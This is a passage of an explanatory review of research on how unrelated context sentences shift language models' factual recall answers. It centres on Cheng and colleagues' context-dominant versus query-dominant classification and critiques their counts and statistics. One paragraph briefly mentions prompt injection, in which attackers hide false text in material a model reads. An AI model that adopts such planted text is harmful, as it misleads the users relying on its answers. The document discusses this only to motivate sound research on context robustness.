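# Context-dominant and query-dominant answers in language model factual recall

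## The question and the background it needs

A language model continues the text it receives, which is called the prompt. It retains many facts from its training on a very large body of writing, and it can often complete a sentence about one of them without consulting a document. But the completion depends on everything in the prompt, and sometimes a sentence unrelated to the fact changes the answer.

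*Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). The model completes "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but it answers "Japanese" when "Honda Civic, produced by Honda." comes before the same words. The incomplete sentence is the query, and any text before it is the context. Cheng and colleagues call this outcome context-dominant, because the model's top answer is one that only the context suggests. If "French" had stayed first with "Japanese" close behind, the outcome would have been query-dominant. Researchers want to know how often each outcome occurs and what inside the model determines which one does.

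The word "Japanese" does not appear in the Honda prompt, so the model cannot simply have copied it. Cheng and colleagues propose that the model combines the kind of answer the query asks for (a language) with a feature of the context (Honda's home country). They call this class-based (mis)generalisation, with "mis" in brackets because the same procedure sometimes produces a correct answer. The model also copies from the context. After "The mother tongue of Dominique Sanda is French", it completes the query "The original language of Puss in Boots was" with "French". They report a high rate of such copying when the context already contains a word of the right class.

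### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt it computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token whose logit is one point above another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Because the probabilities sum to 1, "French" can lose probability when the logit of "Japanese" rises, even if the logit of "French" stays the same. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish a rival's gain from a loss of support for the right answer, since the two may have different causes inside the model.

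Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list of candidates. With randomness turned off, as in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the top token is the answer. In the Honda case, the answer from the context, "Japanese", outranks the earlier answer, but "French" and "English" remain in the top three.

Factual recall is the completion of a fact from what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example "The capital of Hungary is", which a model will probably continue with "Budapest". Whatever the model retains of the fact is stored in its weights, and the answer stored there is called the memorised answer. Models don't retain every fact. The paper tested Pythia, a family of open research models, on queries about six kinds of fact without any misleading context. The smallest model tested completed 13% correctly, and the largest,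 which has 12 billion parameters, completed 53%. A query on its own can therefore produce an answer that isn't a fact. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, for example, the query "Alpha Island is a part of the continent of" produces the answer "Alpha".

Some acquaintance with the machinery helps in following the later evidence. Present-day language models are mostly transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model represents each token of the prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads look back from one token position to that position and the ones before it, weight them, and bring over information from the positions with the most weight. Its feed-forward block then processes each position by itself.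 Both parts add their output to the vector already there:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{\text{old}} + \sum_h \text{Attn}_h, \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into logits. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is therefore the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions.

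In the Honda prompt, the model computes its answer from the vector at "was", and only attention heads move information from one position to another. Anything that "Honda" contributes to "Japanese", or that "A Secret" contributes to "French", must therefore reach "was" through attention heads, perhaps in several steps. This is why so much of the research looks for particular heads that favour one source or the other. The number of heads to search is manageable. Pythia-1.4b, which Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) examine in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 in all. Because every component only adds to the stream, researchers can estimate how much a single head contributes directly to one answer's logit relative to another's.

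### Five kinds of context

Text placed before a query can relate to the fact in several ways. Kukreja and colleagues distinguish five, which they illustrate with the query "The capital of Germany is" and the resulting change in the logit of "Berlin".

| Kind of context | Example | Bearing on the queried fact | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | States the correct answer | +4.8 |
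| Contradicting | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | States a false answer | −2.6 |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | Same relation, another subject | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | Neither states nor contradicts the fact | −1.1 |
| Random token | "Calculator." | Makes no statement | −0.2 |

These figures come from a single query, so they don't establish a general ranking of the five kinds. They do show that a sentence's effect isn't always obvious from its content. The sentence about Paris raises the logit of "Berlin", presumably because it demonstrates the kind of completion that fits the query. A longer irrelevant sentence, about computers performing mathematical simulations, lowers the logit by 2.3, nearly as much as the false sentence about Munich.

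Researchers have no settled names for these kinds of context. Kukreja and colleagues call supporting context "golden" and contradicting context "counterfactual". Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, use "counterfactual" for a false claim about a different subject from the one in the question, such as "On the inside, bananas are green" before a question about the colour of mangoes. This claim does not contradict the fact being asked about, so results for it may not apply to the Munich case.

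The term "irrelevant" is even less precise. Work on retrieval systems, which fetch documents and place them before a question, often applies it to any text that lacks the information needed for the answer. Niu and colleagues object that this groups very different texts together. For the query "Greece is located on the continent of", it would cover "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia" and "Greece is in Asia". Under the five-way division, only the sentence about Messi is irrelevant. The sentence about Japan is related, and the one about Greece contradicts the fact that Greece is in Europe.

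The word "conflict" also covers two different cases. "The capital of Germany is Munich" contradicts the memorised fact, so a model that repeats "Munich" has arguably followed the prompt. "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" is compatible with A Secret being in French, because it makes no claim about A Secret. It only suggests "Japanese", which then competes with "French" among the model's own candidate answers. A model that answers "Japanese" has therefore not taken over a false statement from the prompt. Cheng and colleagues distinguish their study from earlier work on this basis.

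Irrelevant context can reduce support for an answer without suggesting another. "Computers are useful" names no city, yet "Berlin" still loses support. Comparing two competing answers therefore suits the Honda case well but this one rather badly. Conflict can also arise without any context. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses "intra-memory conflict" for facts on which the training data disagreed, so that the model's memory is unstable before any prompt interferes.

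### From stray words to irrelevant sentences

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) was an early test of how a single stray word affects BERT, a Google model that fills gaps in sentences. BERT completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but changed its answer to "talk" when "Talk?" came first. In the largest group tested, about 7,000 facts that BERT-large had answered correctly, a random word in front of the query cut precision by 22 percentage points, and a plausible wrong answer cut it by 60. Precision still fell by 41 points when twenty neutral sentences separated the stray word from the query, so the word did not have to be close to the query to affect the answer.

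Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) then tested whole passages in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*. They gave BERT adversarial contexts, which were passages from another question about the same relation with a different answer. In the five-way division, this is related context. BERT-large answered 30.5% of the queries correctly without context and 30.0% with an adversarial passage when a special separator came between passage and query. Without the separator, the score fell by 12.4 points. The researchers suspected that the separator helped because BERT had been trained to judge whether one piece of text follows another. BERT classified only 10 to 14% of the adversarial pairs as consecutive, and RoBERTa, a similar model without that training, was more vulnerable. The explanation remains a hypothesis, but the result matters for later work because Niu and colleagues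 put only a space between context and query.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, turned to context that contradicts the memorised answer. They took passages containing the answer to a question and replaced that answer throughout. A passage on the First World War thus had the United States declare war on Taiwan, and the model, asked whom the country fought, still answered "Germany". Counting only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, they defined a memorisation ratio:

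$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substitutes. The ratio leaves out every response that matches neither, and there were many of those. T5, another Google model, gave the substitute in little more than half of the cases at best after training on one set of questions. It went back to the original answer in up to 20% of cases there, and in up to 75% after training on a set of news questions. The worry in 2021 was thus that models relied too much on memory and ignored the page in front of them. Larger versions of T5 did so more. Further training on altered passages reduced the habit to a negligible level.

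Yu and colleagues reduced the contradiction to one sentence, "The capital of Poland is London", followed it with a question about Poland's capital, and looked for the attention heads behind each answer. In the same year, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that adding irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems sharply lowered accuracy. In 2025, Niu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues connected the two lines of work by applying the methods of the conflict studies to text that contains no information about the queried fact. Niu and colleagues found that a token's score rises merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt, an effect they named contextual entrainment.

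### Why neither source should always win

Neither the prompt nor the model's memory deserves priority every time. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that memory can be out of date. Argentina were football's world champions from 2022 until the final of 2026, so a model trained before that final has an obsolete fact in its weights. If the prompt reports that Spain beat Argentina in the final, the model should use the report. But a model that always deferred to the prompt would also repeat falsehoods planted there, as in prompt injection, where attackers hide their own text in material the model will read. The model may be unable to distinguish the two cases, because in both the prompt contradicts its memory, and the form of the statement doesn't show whether it is a correction or a lie.

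How much a model should rely on context rather than memory also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts between the two reduce performance considerably on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, but only slightly on tasks that need hardly any. Making a model rely more on the context can help, but it does harm when the model should answer from memory.

Context without the answer is sometimes useful, so the choice is not always as easy as with the Honda sentence, which contains nothing worth using. Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the query "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its leading candidates included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence in front saying that the primary language in Russia is Russian, "Spanish" moved up among the leading candidates. The added sentence contained no information about Argentina, but it made clear which meaning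 of "language" was intended. A filter that removed every sentence without the answer would have removed this useful one.

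## How an answer is classed, and how often each source wins

Cheng and colleagues use a four-step procedure to classify an outcome. It compares two ranked lists from the same model, one for the query alone and one for the query with an unrelated sentence in front of it.

1. Run the query alone and keep the ten highest-ranked tokens.
2. Put one unrelated fact before the query, run the model again and keep the three highest-ranked tokens.
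3. Look up each of the three in the list of ten. A token that is on the list is a query-based candidate, and a token that is missing from it is a context-based candidate.
4. Class the case by the token in first place. If that token is context-based, the case is context-dominant. If it is query-based, the case is query-dominant.

In set notation, with $Q$ for the query and $C+Q$ for the query with context, the two kinds of candidate are

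$$C_{\text{cand}} = \{x : x \in A^{\text{top3}}_{C+Q} \text{ and } x \notin A^{\text{top10}}_{Q}\}$$

$$Q_{\text{cand}} = \{x : x \in A^{\text{top3}}_{C+Q} \text{ and } x \in A^{\text{top10}}_{Q}\}$$

The two sets never overlap, and together they make up the top three. The procedure doesn't require anyone to judge what a token means, so it can run on a hundred million prompts. It also doesn't use the correct answer, so both query-dominant and context-dominant answers can be true or false.

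Cheng and colleagues consider only the top three tokens with context because the context has probably strongly boosted any new token that ranks this high. They keep the top ten from the query alone to make sure that a context-based candidate was not already a plausible answer. For example, a token that rises from fifth with the query alone to first with context still counts as query-based, because the query by itself gave it some support. A token that rises from eleventh to first counts as context-based. Cheng and colleagues call the choice of ten conservative and accept that it hides some of the context's influence.

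### The two published examples

For A Secret, the ten tokens kept for the query alone include "French" and "English" but not "Japanese". When the Honda sentence comes first, the top three tokens are "Japanese", "French" and "English". "Japanese" is the only context-based candidate and it ranks first, so the case is context-dominant.

The other example has the query "Prime Minister of Malaysia is a legal term in", which the model completes with "Malaysia". When "City of Boroondara is in Melbourne." comes first, the top three are "Malaysia", "Malaysian" and "Australia". "Australia" appears in neither sentence and was not among the ten tokens for the query alone, so it is a context-based candidate. "Malaysia" still ranks first, so the case is query-dominant, and the answer alone does not show that the context had any effect.

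"Australia" affects the label even though it did not rank first. If all three candidates had been query-based, Cheng and colleagues would have recorded the case as "no influence". They count a case as "query-dominant" only when the context adds at least one new candidate to the top three but none in first place.

### The facts and the models

The queries and contexts both come from ParaRel, a collection of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. Every relation has a sentence template, such as "The original language of [X] was [Y]". The sentence is a query when the object is left off, and it can serve as context for a different query when the object is filled in. The Honda sentence reads oddly because it is the template "[X], produced by [Y]" filled in with a car and its maker.

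Cheng and colleagues used 39 relations with a total of about 27,600 queries. They drew 100 facts from each relation to serve as contexts and paired every query with all of these contexts (about 3,900), which made about 106 million prompts. The answer to a query can change with the context. For example, "The original language of A Hunting Accident was" gets the answer "English" by itself, "Italian" after a sentence saying that Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera, and "Japanese" after one about a Toyota Alphard.

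The round figures can be checked against the published sizes of the 39 relations, which add up to 27,610 queries. One relation, which links musicians to record labels, has only 53 facts, so there are 3,853 contexts rather than 3,900. Multiplying queries by contexts gives 106,381,330, exactly the number of prompts in the counts for Pythia, and the totals for the other two models are less than 0.2% lower. The product matches only if all 39 relations supplied contexts to every query, although Cheng and colleagues describe the contexts as coming from relations other than the query's own. Leaving out each query's own relation would have given about 103.6 million prompts. So roughly one context in 39 was probably a fact of the same kind about another subject, which the five-way division classes as related context rather than irrelevant context.

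Many of the remaining contexts also contain a word of the type the query asks for. Of the 39 relations that Cheng and colleagues sort by answer type, 17 have a place as the answer, seven a company, five a language, three a job and seven something else. Nearly half of the queries (12,950 of 27,610) ask for a place. By these figures, about a fifth of all prompts put a fact about a place before a query about a place. In those prompts the model can copy the place name, whereas "Japanese" in the Honda case has to come from an association. The published counts do not separate the two cases.

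The models were Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B version 0.3, and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed. *Stochastic Parakeets, Peacocks, and Penguins*, an earlier draft by Cheng, Cao and colleagues with identical counts, lists the first model as Llama-3.1 8B, so the exact version is in some doubt. All three are base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. A base model continues the prompt and isn't trained to treat its last sentence as a question to answer, and a text that opens with a Japanese car may well go on to mention something else Japanese.

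Cheng and colleagues allowed the models to output only tokens that begin with a capital letter, which affects every ranking in the experiment. The rule suits countries, languages and companies, and it removes continuations such as "a" or "the", which would otherwise take up places in the top three. It also removes answers like "love" and "football", which Niu and colleagues found among Llama's candidates for the language of Argentina. "Top ten" therefore means the ten highest-ranked capitalised tokens, some of which may have ranked far lower in the full vocabulary. The rule works less well when the answer is an ordinary noun. For "David Gates plays the", after a sentence saying that Grant Green plays jazz, the context-based candidates were "Bee" and "Beach". The model could output "Guitar" there, but not "guitar".

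### The four-way count

A prompt has four possible outcomes, since the top three may be all query-based, all context-based, or mixed with either kind in first place. Cheng and colleagues print percentages for all four, but those for Llama add up to 101. The percentages in this table are recomputed from the number of prompts in each group, which their appendix gives.

| Top three with context | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
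|---|---|---|---|
| All query-based (no influence) | 47.9% | 48.0% | 39.3% |
| Mixed, query-based first (query-dominant) | 26.3% | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| Mixed, context-based first (context-dominant) | 15.1% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| All context-based (context-dominant) | 10.7% | 10.3% | 14.3% |
| *Context-dominant share of the influenced prompts* | *49.5%* | *50.6%* | *55.2%* |

For Llama, Cheng and colleagues print 27.9% in the second row and 10.1% in the fourth. For Mistral, they print 17.0% in the third row of the main table and 16.0% in the appendix. Two of these errors, 27.9% and 17.0%, probably come from reading millions of prompts as percentages, since the Llama group contains 27.9 million prompts and the Mistral group 17.0 million. The Mistral error carries over into the text, which gives the context-dominant share of influenced prompts as 52.5% instead of 50.6%. These errors don't change the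 overall pattern, but the counts are a safer source for anyone quoting the figures.

The experiment's best-known result, shown in the last row, is that the context wins in about half of the prompts where it has an influence. Of all prompts, 25.8% were context-dominant for Llama, 26.3% for Mistral and 33.5% for Pythia. So a sentence unrelated to the question put a new answer in first place in a quarter to a third of cases, which is still a lot.

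The even split also hides a difference between the two kinds of context-dominant case. In the mixed groups, where the top three include candidates from both the query and the context, the query wins more often, taking first place in 63% of cases for Llama, 62% for Mistral and 59% for Pythia. The context draws level overall only because of the last group, which makes up about two fifths of the context-dominant cases in each model. In that group, none of the query's ten original candidates is left in the top three, so it seems a stretch to call these cases close contests between two answers. When Cheng and colleagues later looked inside the models for competition between the two sources, they took their examples only from the mixed groups.

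The ranks show only that a context-based candidate is new. Cheng and colleagues used human annotation and a statistical measure of association to test whether such candidates derive from the context.

### Other wordings of the same queries

Every query came from a template, so the results could depend on the wording. ParaRel has several templates for most relations, so Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3 8B with different templates picked at random. For instance, "[X] passed away at" became "[X] died in", and "[X] works as" became "The occupation of [X] is".

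The results changed little with the new templates. Of all prompts, 48.7% showed no influence, 27.7% were query-dominant, 13.8% were context-dominant with mixed candidates, and 9.8% had context-based candidates only. The two context-dominant groups together made up 23.6% of all prompts, down from 25.8%, and 46% of the influenced prompts, down from 49.5%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that wording has no major impact, and the phenomenon does not depend on one set of phrases.

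The check is a mild one, though, because 13 of the 39 templates are identical in the two published lists, including those used in both worked examples. Several others changed by only a word or two, such as from "is a part of" to "is part of". All of them remained bare declarative fragments. The experiment did not test queries phrased as questions, or a line between the two sentences telling the model to ignore the first.

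### Accuracy and changed answers

Researchers usually test whether irrelevant text harms a model by comparing its accuracy with and without the text, and Cheng and colleagues did this too. They ignored capitalisation and counted an answer as correct if the model's top token occurred anywhere in the right answer, so "New" was correct for "New York". On this lenient measure, the context lowered accuracy only slightly, from 47.2% to 43.1% for Llama, from 38.2% to 35.3% for Mistral and from 30.9% to 28.0% for Pythia.

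They also measured the answer change rate, which is the share of prompts whose first-ranked answer differs once the context is there:

$$\Delta\text{Rate} = \frac{\#\{A_{C+Q} \neq A_Q\}}{\#\{\text{prompts}\}}$$

The share of answers that changed was 38.3% for Llama, 48.0% for Mistral and 57.1% for Pythia. Llama's accuracy fell by only four points despite these changes.

The gap has two causes. For a thousand average prompts, Llama gives 472 right answers without context. Adding context makes 115 of those answers wrong and corrects 74 others, so the changes largely cancel, leaving 431 right answers. Another 194 prompts go from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer, which does not affect accuracy. Together, these account for the 383 changed answers.

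| Share of prompts | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 35.7% | 29.4% | 22.4% |
| Right, then wrong | 11.5% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrong, then right | 7.4% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Wrong, then wrong in a different way (recomputed) | 19.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Wrong, with the same answer both times (recomputed) | 26.0% | 22.6% | 20.5% |

Some wrong answers become right when context is added, even though the context contains nothing about the fact. This may be a lucky match. If the Honda sentence came before a query about a film that really was in Japanese, the same association would produce the right answer. The context may also show the model what kind of answer fits. Asked for Alpha Island's continent without context, the model answers "Alpha". It answers "Asia" after a sentence about Buddhism in the Indo-Greek Kingdom and "Europe" after one about the Swiss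 Council of States. Both answers are continents, and across thousands of queries some guesses of that kind will be right. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two explanations.

The models also changed right answers much less often than wrong ones. Calculations from the table show that Llama changed 24% of the answers that were right at first and 51% of those that were wrong. The figures are 23% and 63% for Mistral, and 27% and about 70% for Pythia. The three models therefore change correct answers at nearly the same rate. Pythia's much higher overall change rate comes from its wrong answers, which are more numerous and change more often. A plausible reason is that a wrong answer is often a weak guess, only slightly more probable than several alternatives, so a small shift in probability can change which answer ranks first. A fact that the model knows well would have a larger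 lead.

The change rate and the four-way count overlap but measure different things. Every context-dominant case involves a changed answer, because a token outside the query's top ten cannot have been its first choice. But an answer can also change without being context-dominant. If the Honda sentence had merely put "English" above "French", the answer would have changed, but both tokens are query-based. Such changes must be common. Llama changed its answer on 38.3% of prompts, and only 25.8% were context-dominant, which leaves about 12 points for changes among the query's own candidates. For Mistral and Pythia the remainder is over 20 points. These differences are approximate because the change rate, like accuracy, is averaged over the 39 relations, so a relation with 53 queries counts as much as one with 959, while the four-way count pools all the prompts.

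Far newer models show the same cancelling of gains and losses. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words, made from random letters, in front of questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question twenty times without context and twenty times with it, spread over ten different contexts, and took the share of correct replies as the model's chance of getting that question right. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in that chance for question $i$, the ordinary effect on accuracy is the mean of the $\Delta_i$. Their measure of instability drops the signs first:

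$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If one question goes from always right to right half the time, and another does the reverse, accuracy does not change but the instability is 50 points. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the losses on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. Because replies vary from run to run anyway, they estimated how large both measures would be by chance and subtracted that.

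Of the four benchmarks, SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, is the closest to factual recall. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 answered 50.0% of its questions correctly without context and lost 0.9 points with context. Its instability was 2.4 points, and the worst-hit tenth lost 11.0 points on average. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 1.8 points overall, but its instability was 9.6 points and its worst-hit tenth lost 51.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall accuracy dropped 5.9 points on the same questions. Across the four benchmarks, a model's uncertainty about a question without context was modestly related to how much its performance changed (a rank correlation of 0.21), but barely predicted whether the change was for better or worse. This fits the pattern in the older models, where the less certain answers changed most.

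The two experiments are not directly equivalent. Zhang and colleagues used a context thousands of tokens long, while Cheng and colleagues used a single sentence, and random letters don't suggest a rival answer as Honda suggests "Japanese". Zhang and colleagues also scored replies only as right or wrong, so their instability measure stays at zero when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, but such switches were the largest group of changes in all three older models.

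## What the split measures and what it misses

A context-based candidate is new to the top of the ranking, but it didn't necessarily come from the context. Any added text can reorder a model's weaker guesses and move one into the top three by chance. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues drew 500 context-based candidates at random from both query-dominant and context-dominant cases. They judged by hand whether each candidate used an identifiable feature of the context's subject or object, and whether it belonged to the class of answer the query requires.

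Of these candidates, 81.6% used a feature of the context, 84.4% belonged to the right class, and 71.0% did both. For example, when "Hanoi is a twin city of Bangkok" preceded the query "The mother tongue of Louis Legendre is", the candidates included "Vietnamese" and "Thai", which meet both criteria. When "Lee Jong-hyun plays the guitar" preceded a query about the continent of the Northern Foothills, the candidates included "South" and "Korea", which fit the guitarist's nationality but don't name a continent. "Bee" and "Beach", the candidates that followed the sentence about Grant Green and jazz, meet neither criterion.

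One published example fits the definition poorly. When "Samuil Marshak passed away at Moscow" preceded the query "Jean Metcalfe, who is employed by", the candidate answers included "BBC" and "Radio". Both were annotated as the right class of answer but as having no link with the context. Metcalfe was a BBC broadcaster, so the added sentence seems to have helped the model recall a fact about her, perhaps by showing it what kind of statement to complete. "BBC" still counts as context-based. Of the 500 candidates, 92 (18.4%) had no identifiable link with the context, so whether "context-based" describes them is unproven.

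The true share could be higher, because the annotation was generous. For the Hanoi sentence, English, French and Chinese were among the languages that would have counted as using the context. "Europe" would have counted after the sentence about the guitar, on the grounds that guitars originated in Spain. For a query about a continent, annotators accepted "Asia" and "India" together, apparently because one good candidate was enough. With lists this broad, some matches will be coincidences. To measure how many, annotators could have judged the same candidates beside contexts from other prompts, but Cheng and colleagues describe no such control. They also give no figure for agreement between annotators.

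### Class-based (mis)generalisation

Cheng and colleagues propose a two-step procedure to explain the candidates that pass both tests. The model first derives an abstract class from the query, such as "languages". It then selects a feature of something in the prompt that suits this class and combines the two. For example, the Honda Civic's features include its type (a car model), its country (Japan) and its year (1972). If the query asks for a language, the country is useful but the year is not. The same procedure would give "French" if applied to the query's own subject. On this view, one procedure produces both right and wrong answers, depending on where the feature comes from.

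The annotation gives this account some further support. Of the 408 candidates that used a context feature, 355 (87%) belonged to the right class, compared with 67 of the other 92 (73%). The first percentage should be higher if the class guides the choice of feature, but stray tokens like "Bee", which neither use a context feature nor belong to the right class, may account for part of the difference.

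The 71.0% does not separate copied answers from derived ones, though, which matters for the hypothesis. When "French" already appears in the context, the model can copy it, and contextual entrainment would raise the word's score even if the model had inferred nothing about classes. "Japanese" after the Honda sentence is better evidence because the model can't have copied it. Cheng and colleagues treat copying as a special case of class-based generalisation, but counting only derived answers would have tested the idea more strictly.

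Even a derived answer could have a simpler explanation. The Honda sentence might slightly raise the score of everything associated with Honda ("Japanese", "Tokyo", "engine"), while the query raises the score of every language. "Japanese" would then score highest because it gains from both, without the model selecting a feature to suit a class. The outputs would look the same under either explanation, so only evidence from inside the model could distinguish them.

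### A statistical test of the link

Hand annotation depends on someone recognising a connection. Cheng and colleagues added a test that doesn't, based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(C, A) = \log \frac{P(C, A)}{P(C)\,P(A)}$$

$C$ is a context and $A$ is the candidate associated with it. For each class of answer, combining 100 contexts with 100 queries gave 10,000 answers. Suppose that 80 of these were "Japanese" and that 40 of those 80 followed the Honda sentence. Then $P(C,A)$ is 0.004, $P(C)$ is 0.01 and $P(A)$ is 0.008. The ratio $P(C,A)/(P(C)P(A))$ is 50, and its natural logarithm is 3.9. An unrelated pair would score 0.

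The mean PMI was 3.9 for Llama-3 8B, 3.7 for Mistral 7B and 3.8 for Pythia 6.9B. It was 4.2 to 4.3 for two larger models and for Llama-3 8B with reworded templates. All these values are close to the maximum. Each context makes up exactly one hundredth of the prompts, so PMI can't exceed the logarithm of 100, which is about 4.6 if the logarithm is natural. A candidate reaches that limit when it appears after only one context.

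The way Cheng and colleagues formed the pairs builds in part of the association. They matched each context with its own candidate, a token that had already appeared after that context, and then measured whether the two occur together. A token that turns up by accident just once in the 10,000 answers scores the full 4.6 when paired with the context it followed. Cheng and colleagues tested their means against zero, but pairs chosen this way would average more than zero even if the contexts had no effect. A fairer baseline would shuffle the answers among the contexts, choose candidates by the same rule and compute the mean again. They report no such baseline, and they don't say how they chose one candidate when a context had produced several.

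The reported p-values, 0.0006 to 0.001, also look odd for 100 pairs, because test statistics of 6.6 to 8.1 would then give p-values far below one in a million. The published figures match a one-sided test on five values, presumably the means of the five classes of answer. The link itself is not in doubt, since a context that produces "Japanese" after many queries is not doing so by chance, and the annotation also supports the link. But the mean PMI is a poor measure of the link's strength.

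### What the label says about the answer

The split records which kind of candidate came first, not whether the answer is true. Cheng and colleagues mention a case in which Llama-3 answers "Portuguese" based on the context and happens to be right. Query-dominant answers can be wrong. Llama gave the same wrong answer with and without the context on 26% of prompts, and none of these can be context-dominant. If "Alpha" stays first as the continent of Alpha Island while "Europe" enters the top three, the case is query-dominant even though the model has not named a continent.

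Researchers interested in harm need a measure based on whether answers are correct. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), which tests models on questions about public companies, uses three such measures. The correction rate covers answers that change from wrong to right with context. The misleading rate covers answers that change from right to wrong under false context, and the distraction rate covers the same change under irrelevant context. None of these rates depends on where the new answer came from.

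The context-dominant label also gives little information about how the model reached its answer. "Japanese" can overtake "French" because its own score rose or because the score of "French" fell. The model may have copied a word, followed an association, or merely understood the query better, as with Jean Metcalfe.

### Influence that goes uncounted

On roughly 12% of prompts, the context changed Llama's answer, but the new answer still counted as query-based. Some of these prompts must be in the "query-dominant" group, but probably not all. For Mistral and Pythia, the shares are about 22% and 24%, while only 26% and 27% of their prompts are query-dominant. If all those changed answers were in the query-dominant group, they would make up more than four fifths of it, which is hard to believe because the group is defined by the query's candidate staying ahead. Many of the prompts labelled "no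 influence" must therefore have changed their answer.

"No new candidate in the top three" would be a more accurate name for that group. Even when the order stays the same, the probability of "French" may have fallen from 90% to 40%, which the ranks would not show.

The two thresholds also affect the results differently. Whether a case is context-dominant depends only on whether the first-ranked token was in the query's top ten. The choice to look at the top three tokens affects only how many of the remaining cases count as influenced. If Cheng and colleagues had looked only at the top token, every influenced case would have been context-dominant by definition. If they had looked at the top five, more cases would have moved from "no influence" to "query-dominant", and a smaller share of influenced cases would have been context-dominant. The finding that about half of the influenced prompts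 are context-dominant therefore depends on the choice of three, but the context-dominant share of all prompts (25.8% for Llama) does not.

That share depends on the number ten. A longer list for the query alone would turn some context-based candidates into query-based ones, and a shorter list would do the opposite. Cheng and colleagues publish no results for other values. Ten is also a stricter test for some queries than for others. There are only seven or so continents, so if the query alone leads the model to predict continents, its top ten can easily include them all, and no continent suggested by the context could then count as new. "Asia" and "Europe" could count as new for Alpha Island only because the model had ranked neither in its top ten for the query alone.

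Using single tokens creates further problems. "South" and "Korea" took up two of the three places with one idea, and "Malaysia" and "Malaysian" did much the same. The token "New" could be the start of New York or New Delhi. If the query alone suggested New York and the context suggested New Delhi, the top token would not change and the context's influence would go unnoticed. Restricting the rankings to capitalised tokens distorts them further.

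Finally, a query-based candidate isn't always a memorised fact. Llama answered fewer than half of the queries correctly without context, even on a lenient measure, so in many cases the context competed with a guess. Fouilhé and colleagues show how this can mislead. Asked who wrote a book or founded a company after reading a false statement, the smaller models almost never gave the memorised answer, which looked like faithful reading of the context. But without the false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters had named no authors correctly, so there was no memory for the context to override. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more, so the context did compete with memory. The published four-way counts don't separate queries the model can answer from those it can't.

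### Other yardsticks

Other measures use the scores or probabilities themselves, which avoids cut-offs in the ranking. The most direct one reads off two numbers. If $a_{\text{ctx}}$ is the answer that the context suggests and $a_{\text{mem}}$ is the memorised one, Fouilhé and colleagues report

$$P(a_{\text{ctx}} \mid C+Q) \quad\text{and}\quad P(a_{\text{mem}} \mid C+Q)$$

and count the larger as the winner. They also classify the text that the model actually writes, up to ten tokens, and find that the two methods largely agree. A closely related quantity is the logit gap, which *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) uses to follow how repeating a claim moves a model:

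$$z_{\text{ctx}} - z_{\text{mem}} = \log \frac{P(a_{\text{ctx}})}{P(a_{\text{mem}})}$$

The sign of the difference between the two answers' scores shows which answer is ahead, and its size shows by how much. Both measures require specifying the two answers to compare. A contradicting context supplies the pair, but with an irrelevant context, someone has to choose the competing answer, such as "Japanese".

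The memorisation ratio of Longpre and colleagues, $p_o/(p_o+p_s)$, summarises such conflicts over many questions, leaving out answers that match neither the model's memory nor the context. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, object that such ratios give one number for a whole model, although some contexts are more persuasive than others and models are more easily swayed about some subjects. The ratio also can't be applied when the context agrees with the model or is irrelevant to the question, because it only measures conflicts.

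To follow one answer at a time, Kukreja and colleagues measure how far the context moves its logit and its log-probability:

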